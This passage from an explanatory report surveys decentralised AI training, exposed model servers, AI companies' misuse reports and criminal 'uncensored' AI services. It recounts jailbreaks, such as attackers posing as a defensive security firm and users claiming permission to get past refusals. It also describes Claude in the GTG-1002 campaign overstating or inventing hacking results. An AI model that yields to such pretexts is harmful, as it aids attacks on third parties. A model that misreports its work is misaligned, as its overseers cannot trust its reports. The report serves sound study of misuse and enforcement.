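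| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 330 machines in total, about 60 at a time | Mostly gaming and workstation cards, plus Pluralis's own machines | – |

INTELLECT-1 ran entirely on H100s, which are data-centre chips. Its successor, INTELLECT-2, was more widely spread, with more than 800 machines contributing. The machines that generated attempts at problems used four times as much computing power as those that updated the weights. But the project started from QwQ-32B, a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the expensive initial training had already taken place elsewhere. Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-3, a larger project, in a centralised setting.

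Nous Research trained Consilience on its network Psyche. The model's weights alone would take 80 GB at 16 bits, far more than a gaming card holds, so participants almost certainly used servers. The checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested scored no better than guessing on MMLU. Nous Research says in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that the run proved the method could work and that the company would now train several new models in parallel, with more emphasis on quality.

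Covenant-72B is the largest completed run of 2026 for which detailed results are public. Templar organised it on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own tokens. Anyone could join without approval, but they needed a machine with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. On average, about 136 of these chips contributed to each round. Each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the slow connections added little time. The model scored slightly higher on MMLU than Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text.

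In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) disputes the record, saying it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 with technology developed with China Mobile. The company bases this claim on parameter count, but a larger model can take less computation to train than a smaller one if it is trained on less text. In March 2026, the company announced that it had begun to retrain the model publicly, which would make the claim easier to check.

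Pluralis-8B came closest to training on ordinary people's hardware. It split the model's layers into seven stages, so each contributor needed a graphics card with only 24 GB of memory. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, machines joined the network 669 times and left 607 times. The network produced 63% as much training per unit of computing power as a conventional cluster of H100s.

Avraham and colleagues nevertheless write that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Pluralis ran the first and last stages, which together held 12 of the model's 32 layers, on its own cloud machines, and kept four of its own machines in each of the five middle stages. It also ran the first 5,000 of the 60,000 training steps alone. If all the machines were equally fast, outsiders did a little over 40% of the work. Some of the outsiders' machines were probably in data centres too,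 because the median contributor had 504 GB of main memory, which is normal for a server and very unusual for a gaming computer.

Advocates sometimes leave these details out. The Fair Observer opinion piece *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) claims that the Covenant and Pluralis runs both took place "entirely outside a corporate data center", and that Pluralis used thousands of GPUs. The technical reports contradict the claim about GPUs and make the one about data centres very hard to believe.

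### The distance to the frontier

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so Covenant-72B needed about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4.

Epoch also found that the scale of internet training had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. The 2026 results suggest slower growth. By the same six-operations rule, Covenant-72B used less than twice the computation of Consilience, the previous year's largest run in the table.

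Slow connections may not be what holds these networks back. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no core technical obstacle rules out volunteer training, and Epoch broadly agrees. When machines split a model by layers, doubling its width doubles the data that passes between them but quadruples the calculation on each, so communication takes up a smaller share of training time for larger models. For exchanges between complete copies of a model, *SPICE* (2026) found that sending fewer numbers to more participants trained the model better than sending more numbers to fewer participants.

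The harder task is to collect enough processors. Epoch examined two precedents. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to train a model like GPT-4. Bitcoin's participants, who are paid, run equipment worth about $30 billion. AI chips worth the same amount could train a model with 3 × 10^27 operations. Epoch concludes that training runs over the internet could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

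Large companies also spread training over several sites, mainly to find enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a run that draws 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites. A regulator could quite easily find a dozen sites that each use about as much electricity as a power station produces, so this form of decentralised training does little to weaken oversight.

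### Servers left open by mistake

Someone who wants free inference without joining a network can use machines whose owners have left them open. By default, the desktop program Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but many people change this setting without adding a password.

*Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 such hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Many were online only briefly, and 36% appeared just once. A core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. The Hacker News (2026) reports that just over 30% of the hosts were in China. The security firm Cyera later estimated that about 300,000 servers were exposed (cited in NewMaxx, 2026).

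More than 48% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study advertised that their models could use tools. At least 201 used a standard instruction for the model to ignore its safety training. An outsider could use an open host to write spam at the owner's expense. If the model is connected to tools or private documents, the outsider might get it to reveal files or take actions on the owner's systems. Malicious traffic from a host on a home connection can also look like an ordinary household's traffic.

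The study measured exposure, though, and provides much less evidence of how often anyone abuses the exposed hosts. Their total capacity is also smaller than their number suggests. SentinelLABS identified 5,000 capable hosts that were online 87% of the time. At 14 tokens a second each, a cautious estimate based on the earlier figure for an ordinary computer, they could write about 10 million 500-token messages a day. About 35 gaming cards could do the same with batching. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, enough for phishing but probably not for difficult intrusions. The hosts would attract criminals mainly because the capacity is free and no company checks the prompts.

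### What an authority could still switch off

Decentralised training networks still have central points of control. Pluralis runs the Authorizer, a service that checks each machine's hardware and software, assigns it a stage and issues a short-lived credential. The company removes a participant by declining to renew its credential. A court order against Pluralis could therefore have ended its training run within hours.

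On Templar, a program called a validator scores each participant's update and selects the ones to include. Participants uploaded their updates to storage at Cloudflare, which could have closed those accounts. According to Templar's *Checkpoint One*, the validator with the largest stake also maintains the saved copies of the model that latecomers need. Each of these parties can be replaced, but that takes time and agreement among people who may never have met.

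Payment is another weak point. Contributors who earn tokens still pay for electricity and hardware in ordinary money, so they need an exchange to convert the tokens. If the large exchanges stopped trading a network's token, owners of expensive servers would have much less reason to take part. Unpaid volunteers would be unaffected, but they rarely own servers with eight B200 GPUs.

Websites and code repositories offer weaker control. Taking down a project's site would slow recruitment, and removing its code would make updates harder to distribute, but existing copies would still work. Avraham and colleagues note that the two basic programs in their system are enough to train a model without the company's other services. A group with the code could appoint its own gatekeeper. It is still uncertain whether a network can outlive its founders. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network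 on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan to train a far larger model on Templar's former part of Bittensor after a governance crisis. The plan is a bet that the reward system matters more than the people who built it.

Open servers have no coordinator. SentinelLABS found about a third of them at the largest cloud companies, which can contact the customer or disconnect the machine. Home servers are much harder to reach. The study could not determine the type of network for nearly a fifth of hosts. The developers of the client software can release one update that makes the default settings safer for every owner who installs it. NewMaxx recounts that Ollama fixed a serious flaw in February 2026 without marking the release as a security update, and that many owners therefore did not know they needed it.

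### Access, privacy and resilience

Supporters want these networks for reasons other than avoiding rules. The Decoder reports Prime Intellect's view that open development reduces the risk of a few companies controlling AI. Pooled hardware could help universities in countries that have no public cloud region with GPUs. A network spread over many countries can also survive a company's bankruptcy or a government's order to cut off a critic, though it would protect a criminal from such an order too.

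Privacy is a weaker argument for shared machines than for a computer at home. In a Petals-style network, strangers' machines process the user's text, and whoever runs the model's early layers may be able to reconstruct some of it. A customer who rents a machine through a marketplace has to trust its owner, who may be anonymous. Confidential computing could help in both cases, but gaming cards generally don't support it.

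*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that pooled computers may be harder to govern than single large data centres, which are easy to detect and owned by few organisations. At present this matters less than it seems, because anyone who wants an uncontrolled model can download a much better one than Covenant-72B. It would matter more if the leading developers stopped publishing weights, because internet training could then become the main source of new open models. At the scale of Folding@home, such training could pass the EU's threshold with no single data centre to inspect.

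Such networks might not publish their weights, either. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes that participants jointly train and run a model that none of them can extract in full. Nobody could then copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the network could refuse users as a hosting company does. But the participants would set the rules, and a government that objected might have no company it could order to change them.

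## What do AI companies' reports on misuse show?

Nobody keeps central records of how people misuse models on private computers, but companies that run their own closed models do record misuse, and three of them publish some of what they find. OpenAI has issued public threat reports since February 2024. Anthropic published three in 2025, beginning in March, and another in September 2026. Google has updated its findings every few months since at least November 2025. These reports describe in detail how people misuse commercial models, but they contain much less about what those people do after a company turns them away.

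### From a suspicious request to a ban

An investigation may start when a classifier flags an account or when staff go looking for abuse. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, describe a combination of the two at Anthropic. Investigators then look for the user's other accounts and try to identify the user. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes one ChatGPT account whose email address hackers had reportedly also used to send phishing messages.

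Some cases start with an outside tip. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group Wagner, alerted the company to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. A Russian speaker there was using Claude to write scripts for a local radio station.

Once investigators are confident, the company bans the accounts, adjusts its classifiers, and shares its findings with the authorities and other companies. Anthropic can also demand proof of identity from accounts that appear to resell Claude or to operate from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans those that fail the check.

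Companies need this detective work because a single request often looks innocent. OpenAI places much of the activity it finds in a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating a text or fixing code, that may or may not be harmless depending on the user. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. The studio told users that everyone on the apps was human, and over two weeks in April 2026 the personas talked to at least 25,000 of them. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception.

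Linking accounts doesn't work well when the attacker uses a victim's account. One hacktivist in the same report attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen access keys, and the traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners. A provider that investigates such activity first finds the owner of the stolen key.

### Networks, accounts and exchanges

By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, or about two a month. A network can be one person with a few accounts or a large scam centre, so the number is a poor guide to the amount of misuse. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given hackers abilities they couldn't have got from public sources.

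Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and classified 13,873 actions by technique. Of these accounts, 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. If attackers switched to a weaker model on a home computer, it could probably take over much of the preparatory work, but would have more trouble with a live intrusion.

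Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which added up the threat the user seemed to pose, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may account for part of that increase. They included only a small selection of the accounts Anthropic banned, those with enough detail to classify. The score could also have risen because Claude improved, even if attackers asked for the same things as before. The study is better evidence of what attackers who were caught do with Claude than of how fast the danger is growing.

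In its September 2026 report, Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to distillation by the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation is the training of one model on another's outputs. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic calls fraudulent generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 per account. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks*. The two companies compete, and outsiders have no good way to check the attribution.

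Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The report doesn't give the volume of traffic before and after the ban, so readers can't tell how much of it the ban stopped. Anthropic could presumably have compared the two volumes, since it traced both pools to Alibaba.

ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026), an aggregator's summary of a letter to American senators, gives an earlier count of nearly 29 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. If that count was complete, at least 122 million of the later total came after 5 June, and the average rose from about 640,000 exchanges a day to 2.2 million even though Anthropic had already discovered the operation. But Anthropic may have traced more accounts to Alibaba by September. The letter's figure of about 25,000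 accounts is also hard to reconcile with the later figures.

According to Anthropic, another Chinese developer, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a leading model from another American company, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

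Google can detect more kinds of misuse than the other two companies because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins. Mandiant's staff work on the victim's systems and may find traces of any model the attacker used. Google was able to report on PROMPTSTEAL, for example, which is malware that never used Gemini. Help Net Security describes a case from Google's September 2026 report in which an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there. In less than six hours, the attacker planned and carried out a campaign that compromised thousands of other organisations' and users' credentials.

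Google wrote in that report that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. Ten weeks later, Google Threat Intelligence Group published its findings on exploit_agent, the program that found and exploited software flaws by itself. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google now expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months. In one case from the November report, recounted by Help Net Security, a botnet with leaked credentials made millions of requests to language models in about 24 hours before the credentials were revoked. In the worst cases of this kind, the victim's bill reached $1 million.

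### GTG-1002

The most disputed case is that of GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group that used Claude to spy on companies and governments. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the company detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and began to investigate. Anthropic announced the case two months later and attributed it with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

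Guru and colleagues explain that the attackers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on a computer equipped for security testing and connected it to open-source hacking tools. Claude could run the tools itself, read the results and decide what to do next. It searched for weaknesses, exploited them, moved through the victims' networks and copied data out. The group used 30 known techniques, no more than many medium-risk users in the 832-account study, but it received the maximum risk score because Claude linked the steps together with little human help.

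To get past Claude's refusals, the attackers claimed to be a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that there were about 30 targets and that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. According to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*, after the investigation Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations, shared its findings with governments and industry, and added new classifiers.

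Critics objected that nobody else could check the story. Security researchers often publish indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and file fingerprints an attacker used, so other organisations can search their systems for them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who complained that Anthropic had given defenders none. An article by the news site BleepingComputer, copied in the AI Incident Database, reports that Anthropic did not answer its technical questions. It also quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the announcement "marketing guff".

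They also disputed how much Claude had done. Creative Collaboration's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) recounts that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For instance, Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. The 90% figure also depends on what counts as a step. If choosing a victim counts for no more than scanning one of the victim's machines, a model can do 90% of the steps while people make most of the important decisions. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that in the cases it had investigated since, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

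The missing indicators are a good reason to be cautious about the details, but a weaker reason to doubt that the campaign took place. Announcing that its product helped break into government systems could hurt a company's reputation, though it also advertises how capable the product is. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes domains and internet addresses for several of its cases, which other organisations can check.

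The ban took away GTG-1002's accounts, but the group's method spread. Ten months after the announcement, Anthropic found the same method in every class of attacker it had investigated. It added that freely available programs now reproduce much of the software that GTG-1002 had to build around the model.

### An operation that ChatGPT refused to plan

Providers rarely find out what happens after a refusal, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an exception. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and would soon become prime minister. The user's six-part plan included fake complaints from foreign residents and accusations that she had far-right views.

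ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report followed the original plan's structure and covered everything except Inner Mongolia.

OpenAI then searched for the campaign on the public internet. It found a small number of posts on several platforms, starting in late October, that used a hashtag from the status report alongside memes that did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. The memes got few views. The most popular one on the art site Pixiv had 108, and the YouTube videos had fewer than ten each. According to the user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

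Displacement was close to 100%, since the campaign went ahead within about two weeks. The refusal may have delayed the planners or made their plan worse, but nobody has measured either effect. The platforms that removed the accounts probably did more to limit the audience. Another case in OpenAI's report suggests that a post's audience depends more on the account than on the text. A Russian-linked user generated seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. One, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while another, posted by an account with 827 followers, got 57.

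The campaign against Takaichi was a small part of what the user called "cyber special operations". The user's status reports describe hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, more than 100 tactics and locally run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Officials may exaggerate in reports to their superiors, but OpenAI matched some of the claims to real activity online, including a fake obituary for a living dissident. OpenAI did not establish whether a local model or a person did the planning that ChatGPT had refused to do.

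OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead only because the user came back. If it had banned the account in mid-October, its records would have ended with a refused request and a closed account, and the case would have looked like a success.

### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

Researchers can avoid this blind spot by getting evidence from the attacker's side. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected logs from computers that attackers had used. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, explains that programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave a record of the user's prompts on the machine. The logs showed people using AI to write malicious software, expand criminal operations and look for flaws in other people's software.

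Refusals did little to stop them. When a model resisted, the user usually claimed to have permission, and the model complied. One attacker switched from a model that refused to an uncensored version, which completed the task. Another model objected to helping a user who knocked websites offline by flooding them with traffic, but by then the user already had the necessary tools. Biasini found the same pattern across models and platforms.

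This can be true even though OpenAI said in October 2025 that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests". OpenAI was describing responses to openly malicious requests, whereas Biasini could see more of what the attackers ended up with. OpenAI also described a Russian-speaking malware developer who met with refusals, asked for harmless-looking pieces of code, and probably assembled them elsewhere.

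The attackers' own skill made more difference than the refusals. Novices got programs that technically worked but could do little, and couldn't improve them. Experts pushed the models to produce complex and capable software. If that holds generally, bans matter most when the banned user is skilled.

The logs were left behind by attackers, so they probably overrepresent careless ones. Some of the people who looked for flaws may have been doing lawful research. The move to an uncensored model is a single case, so it shows that displacement happens but not how often.

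### What would show that a ban worked?

A provider sees only its own users, so it can't tell from its records whether a banned attacker gave up or downloaded a model and carried on. Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, and are not typical of misuse. Publishing a dramatic case advertises the model's power and the company's vigilance, while a provider may never report abuse that it failed to notice for a year.

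The reports still help the companies' investigators find misuse. OpenAI credits Anthropic's work with helping it connect an influence operation on Claude to a group it had banned from ChatGPT the year before. But to judge whether enforcement reduces harm, one would need to know what share of attackers a provider catches and how many of them continue elsewhere.

The first figure could come from firms that investigate break-ins. Whenever they find an attacker who used a provider's model, they could ask whether the provider had already found that attacker too:

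share caught ≈ attackers the provider had already found ÷ all attackers the investigators found using its model

If investigators found 50 such attackers and the provider already knew of 20 of them, the provider's estimated detection rate would be about 40%. The true rate would probably be lower, because careless attackers are easier for both investigators and the provider to find.

For the second figure, someone would have to follow a sample of banned groups for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and record which of them reappeared with another account, another company's model or a local one:

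share displaced ≥ groups seen active again ÷ groups followed

The number of banned groups seen to reappear is a minimum, since some would continue undetected. Suppose that a provider caught 40% of attackers and that 60 of 100 banned groups reappeared. Its bans would then stop at most 16% of the attackers who used its model (the 40% caught × the 40% not seen again). Comparing activity before and after the ban would be better still, because a ban has partly succeeded if the group returns at a tenth of its former volume.

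No provider could collect these figures alone. Companies would have to pool information about the people they ban, preferably through an independent body. Someone banned by mistake could then fall under suspicion at all of those companies. Groups that use local models would also be hard to follow unless investigators obtained their computers, as Talos did.

The black-market price of access to AI models is a cruder measure, but it requires no private data. Google calls the underground shops that resell stolen access "LLM Mixers". If bans and cancelled keys made stolen access scarce, its price should rise relative to what lawful customers pay. Researchers could track this monthly, but they would have to buy samples and test them. Anthropic found one group that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' questions to a different model and stole their login details.

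## What do criminals get when they buy an "uncensored" model?

Sellers of criminal AI services often pass one model off as another. They mostly advertise a private model that will answer anything, but customers have received one of three products.

| Product | What the customer gets | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken wrapper | A commercial model, reached through the seller's accounts, with its refusals circumvented | The company that runs the model |
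| Hosted uncensored model | An open-weight model that no longer refuses, on a server the seller owns or rents | The hosting company, if there is one |
| Fraud | Nothing, or far less than the seller promised | The forum that carries the advertisement |

Sellers describe all three in much the same words, so a customer can rarely tell them apart before paying.

### Fourteen services from 2023

WormGPT, the service that made this market famous, appeared on a hacking forum in mid-2023. It reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. FraudGPT went on sale at about the same time.

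*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, USENIX Security conference, 2024) collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums and found 25 advertisements for 14 AI services, the earliest from April 2023. Monthly subscriptions cost about $65 to $199, while a conventional computer worm sold for $399. The study also found 198 free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two mainstream websites where anyone can set up a chatbot on an existing model. These chatbots would write malicious code, phishing emails or scam pages.

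The researchers paid for ten of the 14 services. Three of those, including WormGPT and FraudGPT, took the money and sent nothing, as other buyers had also complained. Two free samples brought the number of services the researchers could examine to nine. Four ran on OpenAI's models, and two more showed signs of doing so. One appeared to use an altered version of Meta's Llama 2, and the last two relied on prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Some of the nine still wrote malicious code that ran and that common virus scanners missed.

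On 4 January 2024, OpenAI retired two of its older models for all customers, and three of the nine services stopped working. Two others disappeared when their websites closed. By March, only four still worked, but 24 of the 25 advertisements were still up, so counting advertisements would overestimate how many services work.

A seller can also earn money without delivering much. Lin and colleagues traced $28,325 in payments to WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. WormGPT closed in August, according to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), so the last of these customers probably paid for a service that no longer existed.

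The free chatbots lasted longer. The researchers reported them to FlowGPT in October 2023 and to Poe in November, and 150 of the 198 were still available the following March. Those on FlowGPT had been used an average of about 10,600 times, compared with 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary chatbots. The researchers found the chatbots they reported with a keyword search, which Poe and FlowGPT could have done too.

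### What the same names sell in 2026

Most of the evidence since then comes from companies that sell protection against cybercrime. They have a reason to exaggerate the threat, but most of their findings on this market suggest that it is limited. Rapid7 reports that today's WormGPTs share no code with the original and are often simple wrappers around models such as xAI's Grok or Mistral's Mixtral. FraudGPT has also become a wrapper. Rapid7 describes many of the smaller brands as short-lived scams on Telegram, although some provide a model without refusals. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* likewise found that the market had consolidated around sellers of jailbroken access, with few independent models.

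Prices have fallen at the bottom of the market. ReliaQuest's *How Threat Actors Are Using AI in Real Attacks* (2026) found WormGPT copies for $15 to $50 a month, whereas the original cost €109. Custom-built systems cost from $1,500 to more than $8,000.

In August 2026 ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes, published an analysis of Kriminal, a chatbot sold to criminals on the open web from $12.99 a month. ThreatDown read the site's code and found no model of Kriminal's own, though its operators deny that it is a wrapper around other companies' models, according to SiliconANGLE. SC Media's *Kriminal AI service bypasses guardrails by renting legitimate AI models* lists the models as Grok, Anthropic's Claude, Mistral Large and Meta's Llama 3.3. Kriminal reaches them through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many providers.

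SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* explains that both the code and the chatbot's answers pointed to Grok, while the link to Claude is less certain. ThreatDown itself warned that operators can program a chatbot to give any answer about its origins.

### Xanthorox and its suppliers

Xanthorox's sellers advertised it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" for writing malware and phishing messages, but Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Google's own Gemini, tied together with free software. If Xanthorox had been self-hosted, no AI company could have read customers' prompts or withdrawn the model. Instead, customers who believed the advertising were sending at least some of their requests to Google.

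Google disabled all the accounts and projects it could link to Xanthorox. This is much more efficient than banning criminals one at a time, because every customer of a wrapper depends on the seller's accounts. If the seller has only one supplier, a ban interrupts service for all its customers, including those whose own requests would never have attracted attention.

The effect lasts only until the seller finds another supplier. SecureWorld's *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act* reports that in July, five months after Google's announcement, Xanthorox was among four criminal storefronts that ThreatDown had examined, along with WormGPT, Kriminal and DadGPT. All four rented from legitimate companies, and those that recurred included Cloudflare, Google Cloud, OpenRouter, xAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Xanthorox had evidently not disappeared, though a storefront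 may outlive the service it advertises.

Having several suppliers protects a seller. If a seller uses n interchangeable suppliers, and each independently has a probability q of cutting the seller off in a given month, the chance of losing all of them in the same month is

qⁿ.

With one supplier and q = 50%, the seller has a 50% chance of losing the service that month. With four suppliers, the chance falls to about 6%. The formula applies only if suppliers act separately, so they could raise the chance of a shutdown by telling one another whom they have banned.

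SC Media similarly says Kriminal is hard to shut down because each supplier sees only its own part. This applies to the companies that make the models, but less to OpenRouter, since requests to all four models pass through it. If OpenRouter found and closed Kriminal's account, Kriminal would lose access to all four at once, at least until its operators opened another account or went to the providers directly.

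### The trade in stolen access

A wrapper needs accounts, and some sellers steal them. Microsoft brought a case against one such group, which it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group collected customers' access credentials that had been exposed in public sources. It used them to enter AI services, including Azure OpenAI Service, then altered what the services would produce and resold the access with instructions. Some members wrote the tools, and others adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels. The end users made images, many of them fake sexual images of celebrities.

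In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* relies on American computer intrusion, copyright and trademark laws. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation without waiting for a criminal prosecution.

After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members speculated online about who the defendants were. Some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, while others wrote to the lawyers to blame other members. In February Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in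 the United States and abroad.

Microsoft calls the reaction evidence of "a powerful deterrent impact". The quarrels suggest that the lawsuit frightened people, but they are weak evidence that anyone stopped. Microsoft gives no figures on how much stolen access the group sold before and after the seizure. The only number it shows comes from a person who emailed its lawyers and claimed that one of the group's relay services had more than 3,500 users. The sender wanted to incriminate other people, and so may have exaggerated the figure.

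The wider trade has continued. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers who register accounts automatically and pool them, so that losing one to a ban barely disrupts them. Sellers on criminal forums now also offer accounts from programmes in which AI companies give vetted security teams fewer restrictions. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* found one seller who raised the price of such an account from $140 to $600, citing high demand. The same seller offered ordinary access keys for 80% less than the official price.

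ReliaQuest could not confirm that both offers were genuine. If they were, the prices would suggest that bans have not made ordinary stolen keys scarce. The vetted accounts seem harder to get, presumably because the companies check applicants.

### Do criminals prefer open models?

ReliaQuest, which sells security services, reported in June 2026 that criminals increasingly preferred uncensored open-weight models, such as altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen, to commercial ones. Forum members said these models were more predictable, could run privately at home, and did not depend on a company keeping a session open. The members accepted weaker answers in exchange. One complained that censorship had made GPT models "unusable for a long time now".

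ReliaQuest concludes that imperfect safeguards can help even when they prevent no attacks, because the attacks will be of lower quality if refusals push criminals from the best models to weaker ones. This is plausible for difficult work such as breaking into a network, but the difference in quality probably matters little for phishing emails.

The evidence for the shift is thin. ReliaQuest quotes individual posts but does not count how many people hold each view, and one of its examples is evidence against the shift. A forum member argued that the vetted accounts for closed models were "the only stable option", and several others asked how to get one.

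Other companies disagree about where criminals do most of this work. Flashpoint, which monitors criminal forums, says that attackers now generate malicious material mostly in their own closed environments. Transmit Security cites a report in which its competitor CrowdStrike says that familiar hosted products remain the default because they are easy to use and need no equipment. Transmit Security expects criminals to use both, choosing a model for each part of a job.

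These companies are watching different people, and forum researchers mainly see those who like to talk. ThreatDown reports both that malicious AI is moving offline and that criminal services rent their models. These findings are compatible because people who can run a model themselves have less need of a seller, so the sellers are left with customers who lack that skill.

Flashpoint also says that criminals are systematically developing bespoke models, whereas Google Threat Intelligence Group finds that they struggle to do so and rely on mature commercial ones. The disagreement may partly be about what "bespoke" means, since a seller who fine-tunes an open-weight model to stop refusing could use the word for the result. Researchers have found no sign of a capable model trained from scratch in the services they have managed to take apart.

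### Why pay when free models exist?

Public hubs offer many uncensored models, and forum members maintain ranked lists of them, so customers of paid services could often find a free one. One reason they don't is the price of hardware to run it on. A top gaming card costs nearly $2,500, enough for almost 14 years of the cheapest WormGPT copy at $15 a month. People who already own a good gaming computer avoid this expense, but they still need to know how to set up the software.

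Many criminals apparently lack the skills to run a model themselves. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum members who ask one another for help with basic setup, and others who advertise for specialists to run AI for them. A subscription spares them this work, as it does lawful customers.

Quality is the better reason to pay, if the seller delivers it. A wrapper around a leading closed model can be months ahead of any model that runs on a home computer. This probably explains why people ask for vetted accounts at up to $600 while the uncensored models on the same forums are free. But customers can't easily check which model they are using, and a seller can increase profits by substituting a cheaper one.

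Some customers also pay for privacy and don't get it. Xanthorox's customers would have had more privacy by running a small model on their own laptops.

### What would end the dependence?

For simple tasks, sellers could already do without the large AI companies. The 32-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples can produce about 8 billion tokens a month on one machine when serving fifty conversations at once. If each customer used a million tokens a month and demand were spread evenly, one machine could serve about 8,000 subscribers. The number would be lower in practice because demand comes in peaks, but a criminal service would still need very little hardware.

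Some sellers still rent commercial models, presumably because stolen or pooled access is cheap, someone else maintains the system, and the answers are better. The advantage in quality shrinks whenever developers publish a stronger open-weight model. *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (Axios, 2026) cites researchers who say open-weight models are approaching the cyber abilities of closed ones. Closed models keep improving too, so sellers will still need access to them to offer the best available model, but not to offer one that is good enough for fraud.

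The change would shift control from AI companies to hosting companies, which can still disconnect a seller's server but usually see much less of what it does. A seller who loses a server can copy the weights to another, and no developer can retire those weights as OpenAI retired its old models in 2024. If capable models also become easy to run on ordinary computers, customers will have little reason to pay a seller, and investigators will lose the accounts and storefronts they now use to find these services.

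## What happens when payment companies cut off an AI service?

A seller with a model and a server still has to collect money from customers. Most online customers pay by card, and a card payment goes through several companies that can refuse it.

### From the customer's card to the merchant's bank

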